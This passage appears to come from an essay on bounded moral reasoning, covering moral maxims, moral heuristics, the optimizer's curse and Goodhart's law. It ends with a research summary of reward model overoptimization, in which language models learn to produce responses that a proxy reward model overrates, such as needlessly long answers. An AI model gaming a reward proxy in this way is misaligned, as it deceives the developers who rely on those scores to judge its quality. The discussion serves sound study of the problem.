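Agrawal and Danks give a more exact account of how to combine Hare's two levels. In their account, a maxim is a moral rule that a person follows by default and overrides when deliberation is worthwhile and favours doing so. They assume act consequentialism as the criterion of rightness, without endorsing it. The person first decides whether to consider overriding the maxim and, if they do consider it, then decides whether to override it.

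Let following the maxim have a value of 0. Suppose that overriding it would either gain 2*N* or lose 2*N*, that the two are equally likely, and that deliberation would reveal which. A person who discovers a gain overrides the maxim and gets 2*N*. A person who discovers a loss follows the maxim after all and gets 0. The value of deliberating is therefore

½ × 2N + ½ × 0 = N

and the person should deliberate only if *N* is greater than the cost of doing so.

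Suppose Ruth loses 1 unit of value by thinking for a minute, because patients are waiting. A colleague asks whether she enjoyed the cake he baked, and she didn't. A lie would make things better or worse by 0.2, so *N* is 0.1, and deliberating would leave her 0.9 worse off on average. She should tell the truth at once. In one of Agrawal and Danks's cases, a friend who has become ill asks where their weapon is, and seems likely to hurt someone with it. If a lie would make things better or worse by 2,000, then *N* is 1,000, far more than the 1 unit she would lose by thinking for a minute. She should take the minute, and lie if she concludes that lying would prevent harm.

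The equal odds keep the arithmetic simple, but a good maxim should be right far more often than not. If overriding it is better with probability *p*, the value of deliberating becomes *p* × 2*N*. When *p* is 1%, deliberating is worthwhile only if the possible gain is more than 100 times the utility lost by thinking. When an exception is obvious, deliberating may add little. If *p* is 90%, the formula gives deliberation a value of 1.8*N*, but overriding the maxim immediately has a value of 0.9 × 2*N* − 0.1 × 2*N* = 1.6*N*. Deliberating adds only 0.2*N*, so Ruth may do best to lie to a plainly dangerous friend straight away.

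Agrawal and Danks think that people already behave roughly like this. In the *dictator game*, one participant receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. Participants usually give something, but they tend to give a smaller share of larger sums, as they would if higher stakes made them reconsider a norm of fairness. This is weak evidence, because someone who weighed fairness against money every time could do the same. A better test would be whether people take longer to decide when more is at stake.

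The model may also explain why people condemned the brother and sister in Haidt's story but couldn't give a reason. Incest normally brings terrible consequences to mind, as in utility-weighted sampling, and it takes effort to imagine it without them. Haidt's participants had little to gain from that effort, since they would probably never face the question. This explains a quick condemnation better than a persistent one, because participants had already made much of the effort once an interviewer had pressed them for reasons.

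### Rule worship and collapse

Maxims resemble the rules of *rule consequentialism*, on which an act is right if it follows from rules that would have the best consequences if everyone adopted them. Critics accuse rule consequentialists of *rule worship* for telling people to follow the ideal rules even when breaking one would clearly do more good. If rule consequentialists added an exception for every such case, their rules would recommend the same acts as act consequentialism and be no easier to apply. This objection is known as *collapse*. To show how quickly exceptions accumulate, Hare gave a 43-word principle that covered only three features of an act.

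Agrawal and Danks avoid rule worship by letting people override a maxim when the stakes justify thinking about it and they conclude that an exception is better. They avoid collapse because the maxim doesn't have to list its exceptions. Ruth can keep a rule as short as "don't lie" and work out an exception when she needs one, in as much detail as the stakes justify.

To show this, they suggest allowing several lengths of deliberation, with different levels of confidence. Suppose Ruth judges correctly 75% of the time after one minute and 95% of the time after ten. If she judges correctly with probability *r*, the value of deliberating is *rN* − (1 − *r*)*N*, or (2*r* − 1)*N*, because she sometimes overrides the maxim by mistake. The table shows what remains after subtracting 1 for each minute, as before.

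| *N* | Follow the maxim at once | Think for one minute | Think for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0** | −0.5 | −9.1 |
| 10 | 0 | **4** | −1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 499 | **890** |

The answer to rule worship has a drawback, which an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross illustrates. Keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. Ross thought in 1930 that only a much greater difference would justify breaking the promise. In ordinary life, Agrawal and Danks's procedure would usually lead to the same choice, since nobody should spend time looking for a gain of one unit in a thousand. But in Ross's case the person already knows the totals, so deliberating takes no time, and under the procedure she should break the promise.

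### Deciding whether to deliberate

To compare *N* with the effort of thinking, Ruth has to estimate *N*, which also takes thought. She could ask whether that thought is worthwhile, and so on without end. This is the *regress problem*, one of two puzzles in Thorstad (2022), *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*.

Agrawal and Danks reply that people approximate the formula rather than calculate it, perhaps using quick rules that come from experience or evolution. They cite evidence that people adjust how much they think to suit the circumstances. For example, when one of two options is correct 90% of the time, people often choose it only 90% of the time. This makes them right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), whereas always choosing it would make them right 90% of the time. They would behave this way if they imagined a single possibility before each choice and acted on it. When the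 stakes are higher, they choose the better option more consistently, as if they had imagined more possibilities.

This is a good answer to the claim that the regress could never stop. Ruth might think twice whenever someone could get hurt, and she can apply that rule without calculation. But it doesn't show that people stop in the right place. Suppose a caller who sounds like a worried cousin asks which ward Daniel is on, but means to harm him. Ruth tells the truth because nothing in the call suggests that the stakes are high or prompts her to deliberate. The value of a maxim with exceptions therefore depends heavily on how well people recognise the situations that call for thought, and Agrawal and Danks leave open what rules they use for this.

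We could assess such rules using bounded optimality, the standard Russell and Subramanian proposed for computer programs. A hospital could compare the results of different procedures once for all its staff. The comparison would still take work and could be wrong, but nurses would not have to repeat it for each decision during a shift.

*Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)* sets one requirement for any such procedure. Other things being equal, it should have people think quickly about less important matters and slowly about more important ones. A procedure that meets this requirement will sometimes produce an act that isn't the best available. Thorstad calls the resulting puzzle "rational irrationality", and proposes to assess how people deliberate separately from how they act. We can then say that Ruth was right not to deliberate about the cake, even though a kind lie would have been slightly better.

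### More people or further ahead

Agrawal and Danks ask how much to think, but a person also has to decide what to think about. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) model a choice between considering more people and following consequences further into the future.

One model represents the morally relevant world as a network. Each point is a person or another being that matters, and a link means that the condition of one directly affects that of another. An act changes the condition of some points, and its effects then spread along the links step by step. The true value of a plan is everyone's welfare added up over all future steps, with later steps counting for less.

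Since nobody can calculate this, people use a simpler picture in which one point may stand for a group. *Breadth* is the total number of points and links in that picture, and *depth* is the number of steps a person follows. *Regret* is the true value of the best plan minus the true value of the plan the person chooses.

In Kanwal and colleagues' example, a moderator wants to reduce polarisation among two extremists, two moderates and a person who connects them. The moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector. Sanctions also cause resentment, which fades slowly. The table gives the value of each plan, and values closer to zero are better.

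| Steps followed | Sanction extremists only | Sanction extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead will sanction all three people, with a regret of about 0.32. Looking ten steps ahead is enough to find the better plan. But if the moderator's model puts the extremists and the connector in one group, looking further ahead doesn't help, because a plan must treat everyone in a group alike.

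Both mistakes can be avoided without more calculation. The two-step moderator goes wrong by counting everything after the second step as zero. A rough evaluation function that penalised lingering resentment could correct this, and so could the maxim "don't punish people for the company they keep". The maxim would give the right answer here without following any steps, though it would fail if the connector were the one spreading the hatred.

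Kanwal and colleagues prove two simple facts about cost. Holding a picture in mind costs at least an amount proportional to its breadth, and following one plan through it costs at least an amount proportional to breadth times depth. Both follow almost directly from how the model counts work. To get a definite trade-off, they then assume that the total cost is

Cost = αb + βbHᵖ

where *b* is breadth, *H* is depth, α and β are positive, and *p* is at least 1. With a fixed budget, the greatest affordable depth must fall as breadth rises.

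For example, let α, β and *p* all equal 1 and let the budget be 100, so that *b*(1 + *H*) can't exceed 100. Three people who all affect one another have three links and a breadth of 6, which allows 15 steps. Five such people have a breadth of 15, which allows five steps. Ten have a breadth of 55, so even one step would exceed the budget.

The trade-off follows mathematically from this formula, which is an assumption. Kanwal and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people reason more simply when they consider more parties, but such studies don't establish how the effort of human moral thinking grows. Their model also assumes that the person knows everyone's welfare and exactly how effects spread, so all regret comes from simplifying the situation, not from evaluation errors or mistaken beliefs about cause and effect.

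### Ethical theories as approximations

Kanwal and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is that ethical theories are strategies for different moral demands. The table summarises where they place each theory.

| Theory | Breadth | Depth | How a follower chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | High | Moderate | Maximises total welfare |
| Deontology | Moderate | Moderate | Rules out forbidden plans, then picks the best of the rest |
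| Contractualism | Low | High | Makes the worst-off person's result as good as possible |
| Virtue ethics | Very low | None | Acts from a disposition learned earlier |
| Care ethics | Local | Moderate | Attends to close relationships |

They call these placements "deliberately schematic" and don't derive them from the model. Some are more convincing than others. Rules can certainly save work by excluding options. With four possible acts at each of ten steps, there are 4¹⁰ plans, or about a million. If rules exclude two of the four acts at each step, only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans remain. A learned disposition saves even more work, because the person has done it in advance.

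Contractualism fits less well as an approximation. Suppose one plan gives two people welfare of 10 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The utilitarian prefers the first plan because its total is 11 rather than 8. The contractualist in the table prefers the second because its worst-off person has 4 rather than 1. Both have finished their calculations, and the contractualist isn't estimating the utilitarian's total, so a faster computer wouldn't bring them closer to agreement. Kanwal and colleagues accept that disagreements can also come from different views about welfare, but their model makes contractualism look more like a shortcut than it is.

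The researcher Jan Kulveit makes a similar proposal with an analogy from physics. An *effective theory* is a simpler theory that makes good predictions within a certain range. Someone aiming a gun with a pocket calculator should use Newton's laws, even though quantum mechanics is more fundamental, because the quantum calculation would fail. Kulveit argues that deontology and virtue ethics are effective theories of consequentialism. *The Unified Theory of Normative Ethics* reaches a similar conclusion by pointing out that an agent who reasoned only from consequences would have to recalculate whenever new information arrived.

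Kulveit argues for rules on the grounds that we can learn a rule's effects from many applications, whereas we see a single act's effects only once, if at all. His argument for virtues starts from the fact that we leave most of our decisions to other people or to our future selves, and each choice affects what sort of person will make the next one. A driver who doesn't understand cars can't tell a mechanic what to do, and a goal such as "stop the noise" could lead a reckless mechanic to remove part of the brake, so the driver does better to look for someone honest and competent. By the same reasoning, Ruth may do more good by becoming a trustworthy nurse than by trying to plan every future act.

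Kulveit also warns that someone with a clever argument for breaking a sensible rule is probably mistaken. A calculation supports this when exceptions are rare. Suppose that a lie would do more good than the truth in 10 situations out of 1,000, and that Ruth judges correctly 90% of the time. She will recognise nine of the ten useful lies, but she will also approve 99 harmful ones in the other 990 situations. Only 9 of the 108 lies she approves would be justified, so even after deliberating she should stay honest unless the possible gain is more than 11 times the possible loss. If she judged correctly 99.9% of the time, about 91% of the lies she approved would be justified. Agrawal and Danks's basic model assumes that deliberation always reveals the truth, so it leaves out this reason for keeping to a maxim.

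Kulveit acknowledges a weakness in the analogy with physics. Physicists can often derive the simpler theory from the more fundamental one and work out how large its errors will be. Nobody has derived honesty from consequentialism in this way, so we can't calculate where honesty stops being a reliable rule. Kulveit doesn't think adopting deontology or virtue ethics outright is the answer either.

### When moral heuristics misfire

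Maxims are *heuristics*, quick rules that ignore some of the available information. Sunstein argued in 2005 that moral heuristics usually work well but lead to mistakes when people apply them where their justification no longer holds.

One of his examples comes from a 2003 study by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff. Participants chose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first had a 2% chance of dying from the impact, while drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the air bag. More than two thirds chose the first car, although it was almost twice as dangerous. When the choice was simply between a 2% and a 1.01% risk, participants preferred the smaller one.

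Sunstein's explanation is that people follow a rule against rewarding betrayals of trust. The rule makes sense for babysitters and security guards, but not for air bags, which can't betray anyone. Choosing the first car would be justified only if being killed by a safety device were at least 100 times as bad as being killed by the crash (2% = 1% + 100 × 0.01%), which few people would accept on reflection.

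His other examples are more open to dispute. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to schemes that let companies buy and sell permits to pollute, because a price removes the stigma from pollution. Sunstein thinks Sandel has overextended the rule that nobody should be able to do wrong for a fee. We want no assaults at all, but some pollution comes with useful things like cars and power plants. Sandel could answer that he isn't applying a rule of thumb, and that he cares about the attitude a society takes to the environment.

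Barbara Fried, in a commentary on Sunstein, asks how we can tell whether a moral intuition is a heuristic for some further principle or a principle in its own right. We can judge an air-bag buyer's choice by the buyer's goal of staying alive, but Sandel and Sunstein may not share a goal by which to judge the pollution permits. Sunstein (2005), in *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, maintains that we can identify some errors without accepting any contentious moral view. His claim is plausible for the air bags but much less so for the permits.

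Caviola and Greene (2024), in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, look for errors that people would recognise by their own standards. In one study of the footbridge dilemma, 31% of participants approved of pushing the man off the bridge to stop the trolley, but 59% approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. They argue that hardly anyone thinks whether someone uses their hands should matter morally, and they attribute the difference to model-free learning. People have learned to feel bad about pushing because violence usually does harm, and the feeling remains even when pushing would save lives.

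Caviola and Greene acknowledge that calling the use of hands irrelevant is itself a value judgement, though an uncontroversial one. The result also leaves much of the resistance unexplained, since about four in ten participants didn't approve even of the trapdoor. Those people may object to using a man as a means of stopping a trolley, and many philosophers regard that as a serious moral objection. Caviola and Greene don't claim that psychology can prove utilitarianism, and they recommend that utilitarians keep rules against lying and direct harm as guardrails in real life.

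### The case for ignoring information

In *Moral Satisficing* (2010), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that heuristics can lead to better results than a method that uses all the information. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a way of calculating the best mix of investments, but he divided his own retirement savings equally among the available funds. In one comparison, equal division did better than Markowitz's method on several financial measures, even though the method used ten years of data. With 50 assets, the method would have needed about 500 years of data to do better than equal division. As with Dawes's equal weights, using estimates that contained errors did more harm than leaving the estimates out.

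Gigerenzer also disputes that people who can't maximise should come as close to it as they can. The economist Richard Lipsey showed in 1956 that when one condition for an optimum can't be met, satisfying more of the others doesn't necessarily improve the result. For example, Ruth's two mistakes about the jobs cancelled out, so if she had corrected only her forecast for the firm, she would have taken the worse job. We therefore need evidence that partial improvements help, though Lipsey's result doesn't show that they usually fail.

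Investors can compare methods by their returns, but nobody can measure the moral value of a decision in that way, so Gigerenzer's evidence on moral rules is about how people behave. He cites figures showing that about 28% of Americans and 12% of Germans were potential organ donors, compared with 99.9% of people in France and Austria. The French and Austrians count as donors unless they opt out, while Germans have to opt in. In an online experiment, more than 80% of Americans remained donors when that was the default, and only about half as many became donors when it wasn't. Gigerenzer infers that most people follow the rule "if there is a default, do nothing about it".

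He suggests that the rule helps to coordinate a society. It doesn't always help people to act on their own values, however. In Sweden, 81% of people said they would be willing to donate and about 86% were potential donors. In Denmark, 69% were willing but only about 4% were potential donors. The same heuristic matched what most people wanted in one country and not in the other. (These figures count potential donors, not transplants, which depend on much else.)

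Sunstein (2005), in *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong*, replies to Gigerenzer that moral heuristics do lead to moral errors. The Danish figures fit that claim as well as they fit Gigerenzer's view that a heuristic is good or bad only in relation to its surroundings. The two disagree more about what to compare heuristics with than about whether they fail. Sunstein allows that people who tried to judge each case in detail might make more mistakes, especially when their own interests were involved. To justify dropping a rule, we would therefore have to show both that it fails in some cases and that people would do better with something else.

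### Rules that aren't estimates

So far, this section has treated moral rules as substitutes for calculating value. A deontologist can object that some of them instead define a practice, as the rules of chess define the game. A player who sees a forced checkmate should ignore the advice "control the centre", but someone who breaks the rule "bishops move diagonally" to win sooner is no longer playing chess. John Rawls made the point in 1955 with baseball, where a batter can't ask for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole. Promising may work the same way, so that someone who treats every promise as open to recalculation hasn't understood what a promise is. Rawls added that we could still judge the whole practice of promising by its consequences.

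Contractualists hold that an act is permissible if and only if it accords with principles for regulating behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject (Salomon 2024, *Maxim and Principle Contractualism*). Salomon also thinks it is part of our idea of morality that communities adopt its principles and live by them. For contractualists, an act is right because it accords with these principles. The principles don't estimate some further quantity, so a calculation of total welfare can't show that they are inaccurate.

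We can use Ross's promise to tell the two views apart. If "keep your promises" only saves us from calculating, the rule should lose its force once we know that breaking the promise would do slightly more good. Ross thought it kept its force. A consequentialist can answer that Ross's intuition comes from a habit formed in ordinary life, where nobody knows exactly how much good each choice would do. But a deontologist can also attribute the consequentialist's confidence in adding up benefits to habit, and there is no agreed answer to Fried's question in this case.

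Some moral rules are hard to treat as approximations of a utility function because they forbid a person to do something even to prevent several others from doing the same. Portmore discusses these rules in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*. Suppose that Ruth could stop five colleagues from each telling a harmful lie by telling one herself. If she only wanted as few lies as possible, she would lie, but the restriction forbids it. Portmore notes that many philosophers regard such restrictions as a decisive objection to act consequentialism, but argues that it can accommodate them. One way is to let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is choosing, so that Ruth ranks an outcome where she lies below one where five others do. The restriction is then part of the utility function, and an approximation has to capture it.

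Deontologists still need decision procedures. Ruth may be certain that she must keep her patients' confidences and protect them from harm, but have no time to work out which duty is stronger when a patient's sister asks about his medication. Agrawal and Danks suggest that people might keep a default ordering of their duties and revise it only when the situation justifies thinking it through. A maxim such as "say nothing without the patient's permission" would then approximate a judgement about duties rather than a sum of benefits.

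Someone who uses a utility function has to decide whether each moral rule is a substitute for estimating effects or describes something that matters in itself. Suppose Ruth has promised to stay at the hospital until spring. If keeping promises matters to her only because of its effects, those effects belong in the outcomes, and she can follow the rule instead of estimating them. If it matters to her in itself, "I broke my promise" belongs in the description of every outcome where she leaves early, and lowers its utility. If she lowers those utilities and also requires an especially large advantage before she will break the promise, she counts the broken promise twice.

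## How choosing the highest estimate magnifies errors

Whether Ruth estimates utilities from imagined scenes, gambles, fitted scores or weighted features, she will usually choose the option with the highest estimate. An option can rank first because it is good or because she has overestimated it. The more options she compares, the more likely a large overestimate determines her choice.

### The optimizer's curse

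Suppose Ruth compares three flats that would be equally good for her, each with a true value of 0. Her estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average. But the highest of the three is above 0 unless she underestimates every flat, which happens only one time in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three flats, 1.54 with ten and about 2 with thirty, even though every flat is worth 0.

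Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, named this effect and showed that it also occurs when the options differ in value. Let μᵢ be the true value of option *i* and Vᵢ its estimate. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate of the best option, which on average equals the best option's true value. The option that Ruth chooses can't be worth more than the best one. Therefore

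E[highest Vᵢ] ≥ highest μᵢ ≥ E[μ of the chosen option]

Whenever errors can affect which option is chosen, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model performs better on the data used to choose it than on new data. Dawes's fitted weights did worse on new cases for the same reason.

The effect is smaller when the options' true values are far apart, because those differences then determine which option has the highest estimate. The table gives figures for three options with equally spaced true values and the same errors as before. The figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. The original paper gave an average overestimate of only 0.22 for a gap of 1.

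| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% (all are equally good) |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Errors that the options share also matter less, because they cancel out when Ruth compares the flats.

Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that the "curse" is excessive optimism, not necessarily a bad decision. If Ruth knows nothing else about the flats and her estimates are equally reliable, the flat with the highest estimate is still her best choice. But she should expect it to be worse than she estimated, which matters if she is deciding whether to move at all. She may choose the wrong flat if some estimates are less reliable than others, because unreliable estimates are more likely to be extremely high.

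In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated choosing the highest estimate among 30 imaginary charities. Their true effects varied around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half the charities and 200 for the other, more speculative half. The highest estimate belonged to a speculative charity 93% of the time. Although the two groups were equally good on average, a donor who chose the highest estimate among the less speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives on average as one who chose the highest estimate overall.

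### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about an option's value and combine it with a *prior*, a view of how such options vary before we look at this one in particular. Suppose the true values of similar options follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and that an estimate *V* has a normal error with standard deviation *e*. The corrected value is then

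corrected value = α × V + (1 − α) × m, where α = s² / (s² + e²)

If the error is small compared with the real differences between options, α is close to 1 and the correction barely changes the estimate. If the error is large, the corrected value stays near the prior mean.

Suppose flats in the city have an average value of 5 for Ruth, with a standard deviation of 2. She has seen flat A only in photographs, so her estimate of 10 has an error of 3. She has visited flat B, and her estimate of 8 has an error of 1.

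| Flat | Estimate | Error | Weight on the estimate (α) | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 4/13, or 0.31 | 6.5 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 4/5, or 0.80 | 7.4 |

After the correction, she chooses B instead of A. On these assumptions, B has about a 68% chance of being the better flat, and A would come out ahead only if its estimate were above 12.8. In titotal's simulation, the same correction multiplied the ordinary estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. The donor then chose an ordinary charity 90% of the time and did better than with any of the simpler rules.

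Choosing the highest corrected value doesn't cause the same problem again if the prior and the error sizes are right. One reader of Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it would, because the corrected values are also estimates. Among all the flats that Ruth would estimate at 10 from photographs, the average true value is 6.5. Ruth chooses by comparing estimates, so once she has corrected a flat's estimate, she learns nothing more about the flat from its being the highest. The original estimates were right on average for flats of a given true value, but Ruth has to work from the estimate because she doesn't know the true value.

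### Where the prior comes from

The reversal depends on the prior. A would be ahead again if the standard deviation of the flats' values were above about 3.3 instead of 2, or if their average were above 6.75 instead of 5. Ruth can get a fair idea of both numbers by visiting more flats, but someone comparing ways to prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened has no similar cases to learn from.

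A former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell makes this objection in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He accepts the correction for an organisation with good records of what it expected from past projects and what they achieved. He argues that no such records exist for most decisions about charity, and that the usual ways of making up for their absence don't work. Treating every possibility as equally likely is sometimes sensible and sometimes terrible, and a vague feeling that something is implausible may not correspond to any probability distribution. He thinks calling the result a Bayesian adjustment makes a guess look like a well-understood method.

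Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, had already replied to part of this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally* (2011). He agreed that a prior is hard to justify, but argued that leaving it out is worse. For a deworming charity, we could start from the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and we don't have figures for any of them. But in the formula, taking an estimate literally means setting *s* to infinity, as if a charity a million times better than average would be no surprise. The same formula sharply discounts rough claims of a tiny chance of enormous value, because their likely error is as large as the claimed value.

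We can sometimes get a clear answer without knowing the right prior. Karnofsky compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate handled such cases by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average rating, 3.66. By that rule, the new restaurant scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97 and the older one 4.70. The number ten is arbitrary, but any number above about 0.7 puts the older restaurant first. Ruth could try a range of priors on her flats in the same way. If B wins under every prior she finds reasonable, the choice of prior doesn't matter. If the winner changes, she should visit A before deciding.

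A prior can also come from a large family of similar cases. In *A Proposal for Informative Default Priors Scaled by the Standard Error*, van Zwet and Gelman (2022) suggest using such a prior as a default when researchers lack better information about a particular problem. They demonstrate the idea with 86 replication studies in psychology and 178 late-stage clinical trials. Companies that run many experiments also have many similar cases to draw on. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) found in simulations and tests at Meta that their correction reduced bias better than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. These results are encouraging for problems that belong to a large family, but they don't help with the unprecedented outcomes that the objection is mainly about.

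The spread of the estimates can also help us set the prior. If errors are independent of true values, the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. Suppose a set of charity estimates has a standard deviation of 112 lives, and we know their errors have a standard deviation of 50. The true effects then have a standard deviation of about √(112² − 50²) = 100. But as titotal notes, we rarely know how large the errors typically are, because measuring that would require knowing the true effects.

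Another method, the *bootstrap*, needs no prior. We treat the estimates as the true values, generate new estimates by adding random errors of the right size, and see how much the winner is overestimated on average. For Ruth's two flats, the average overestimate is about 1.0, so she would lower A from 10 to 9. She would be less disappointed but would still choose A, because the bootstrap ignores how rare flats worth 10 are. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants, such as an accurate forecast for the winner or the smallest loss from choosing wrongly.

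GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the optimizer's curse. It examines its leading charities closely and discounts weak evidence case by case. For example, it multiplies the estimated effect of deworming on income by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. Adding an explicit correction would partly count the same doubt twice. But titotal suspects that charities with uncertain effects still have an unfair advantage, because GiveWell seems to judge each estimate in isolation, without allowing for the fact that it selects among them. Coverage Critic prefers to use several models and fund projects whose results can be observed. Checking results does reduce error, but an option favoured by most models may have won only because of which models were chosen.

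### Four ways a proxy fails under selection

The errors so far have been random, but when Ruth uses a proxy, there may also be a systematic reason why the highest-scoring options aren't the best. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people rely on them for control. Others have since applied this idea, known as *Goodhart's law*, to many kinds of targets. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) also describes.

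Suppose the managers of Ruth's hospital notice that wards with shorter stays usually give better care, and start using length of stay as a proxy for quality.

| Variant | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy measures value plus something else, and selection favours both | The ward with the shortest stays is good, but it also had unusually healthy patients that month |
| Extremal | The proxy tracks value in the usual range but not beyond it | Five-day stays go with better care than eight-day stays, but after one day patients go home ill |
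| Causal | The proxy and the value have a common cause, so changing the proxy doesn't change the value | Good staffing produces both short stays and good care, so discharging patients earlier on a badly staffed ward doesn't improve their care |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims manipulates the proxy | A ward transfers its slowest patients elsewhere just before the count |

The regressional variant is the same effect as the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. If height and ability were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, players two standard deviations above average in height would average only one standard deviation above in ability. A team that knew the correlation could predict this shortfall, but would still do better by choosing tall players than by choosing at random.

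That calculation doesn't help with the other three variants. A correction based on wards with stays of five to eight days assumes that the same relationship holds for one-day stays. Coverage Critic quotes a similar warning that a response to a medicine that rises in a straight line from 10 to 100 milligrams won't keep doing so up to a kilogram. For the causal variant, the managers would have to shorten stays on some wards and see whether care improved, because more data on existing wards would show the same correlation. Data from before the managers adopted the proxy can't show how staff will manipulate it afterwards.

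### When errors have heavy tails

Even random errors can make selection useless if very large ones are common enough. A distribution has a *heavy tail* when extreme values are rare but far more frequent than in a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of strong selection depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, and *strong* when it is harmful.

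To see how the gain can disappear, suppose Ruth uses a website that estimates how good each listed flat would be for her. The true values and the usual errors each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One listing in a thousand also contains a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, which adds an error with a standard deviation of 100. The table shows roughly the average true value of the flat with the highest estimate.

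| Flats compared | Average true value of the winner without blunders | With blunders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | Less than 0.1 |

Among ten flats, there is probably no blunder, and the best score usually belongs to a good flat. Among 10,000, there are about ten blunders, roughly half of them in the flat's favour, and the flat with the largest of these nearly always gets the highest score. Ruth can conclude from a score of 150 only that the listing contains a mistake. The flat is hardly better than one chosen at random, so by expanding her search from 100 flats to 10,000, she has lost almost everything she gained by searching the first 100.

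With normal errors, a higher score always means a higher expected value. If errors have a heavy tail and true values don't, and the two are independent, the average true value of the options scoring above a cut-off eventually falls back towards the average of all options as the cut-off rises. Ruth can still use Smith and Winkler's general method if she knows how the errors are distributed, and can work out from it that a flat scoring 4 is a better choice than one scoring 40. She can't do this with the simple formula with α, because it shrinks all equally uncertain scores in the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged.

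If the true values have the heavy tail instead, an extreme estimate is more likely to reflect an extreme true value, and the optimizer's curse is weaker. This could matter a lot for charities or research, where a few projects may achieve far more than the rest. But someone who sees only the estimates can't easily tell whether a huge one comes from the true value or from error.

In the example, an option's error is unrelated to its value, so the worst expected result is an average flat. But if landlords hide damp behind fresh paint, low-value flats have large errors, and choosing the highest estimate can be worse than choosing at random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the mathematical analysis to cases where value and error aren't independent.

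### A measured case: learned reward models

Researchers can measure this kind of failure in language models because they can control both the proxy and the quantity it stands for. Developers often use people's choices between pairs of responses to train a *reward model*, a program that scores a language model's responses. They then adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's preferences, and the adjustment can lead the language model to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

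In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true values. They trained proxy models on the gold model's choices, then optimised responses against the proxies. The gold score rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, K, which is 0 if the language model behaves as it did originally and grows as it favours responses that it would rarely have given. If someone generates *N* responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the standard formula is K = ln N − (N − 1)/N. This gives 1.4 for ten responses and 8.0 for 8,192. For models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring responses, the gain in gold score followed a curve of the form

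R = d × (α − β × ln d), where d = √K

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data (α is no longer the weight on an estimate). The curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β × ln d, is zero. The gain falls back to zero when ln d = α/β, where *d* is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Beyond that distance, the model is worse than it was before optimisation.

Some of the mechanisms in the hospital table may be at work here. For example, informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that correcting for length didn't cure over-optimisation and might have made it worse. They studied methods that train a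 language model directly on comparisons, and the same curve fitted their results well, so over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model.

Training a proxy on more comparisons makes it more accurate, but the benefit grows very slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a much larger gold model. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. They varied how many of these responses the proxy could choose from and recorded the highest average gain in gold score.

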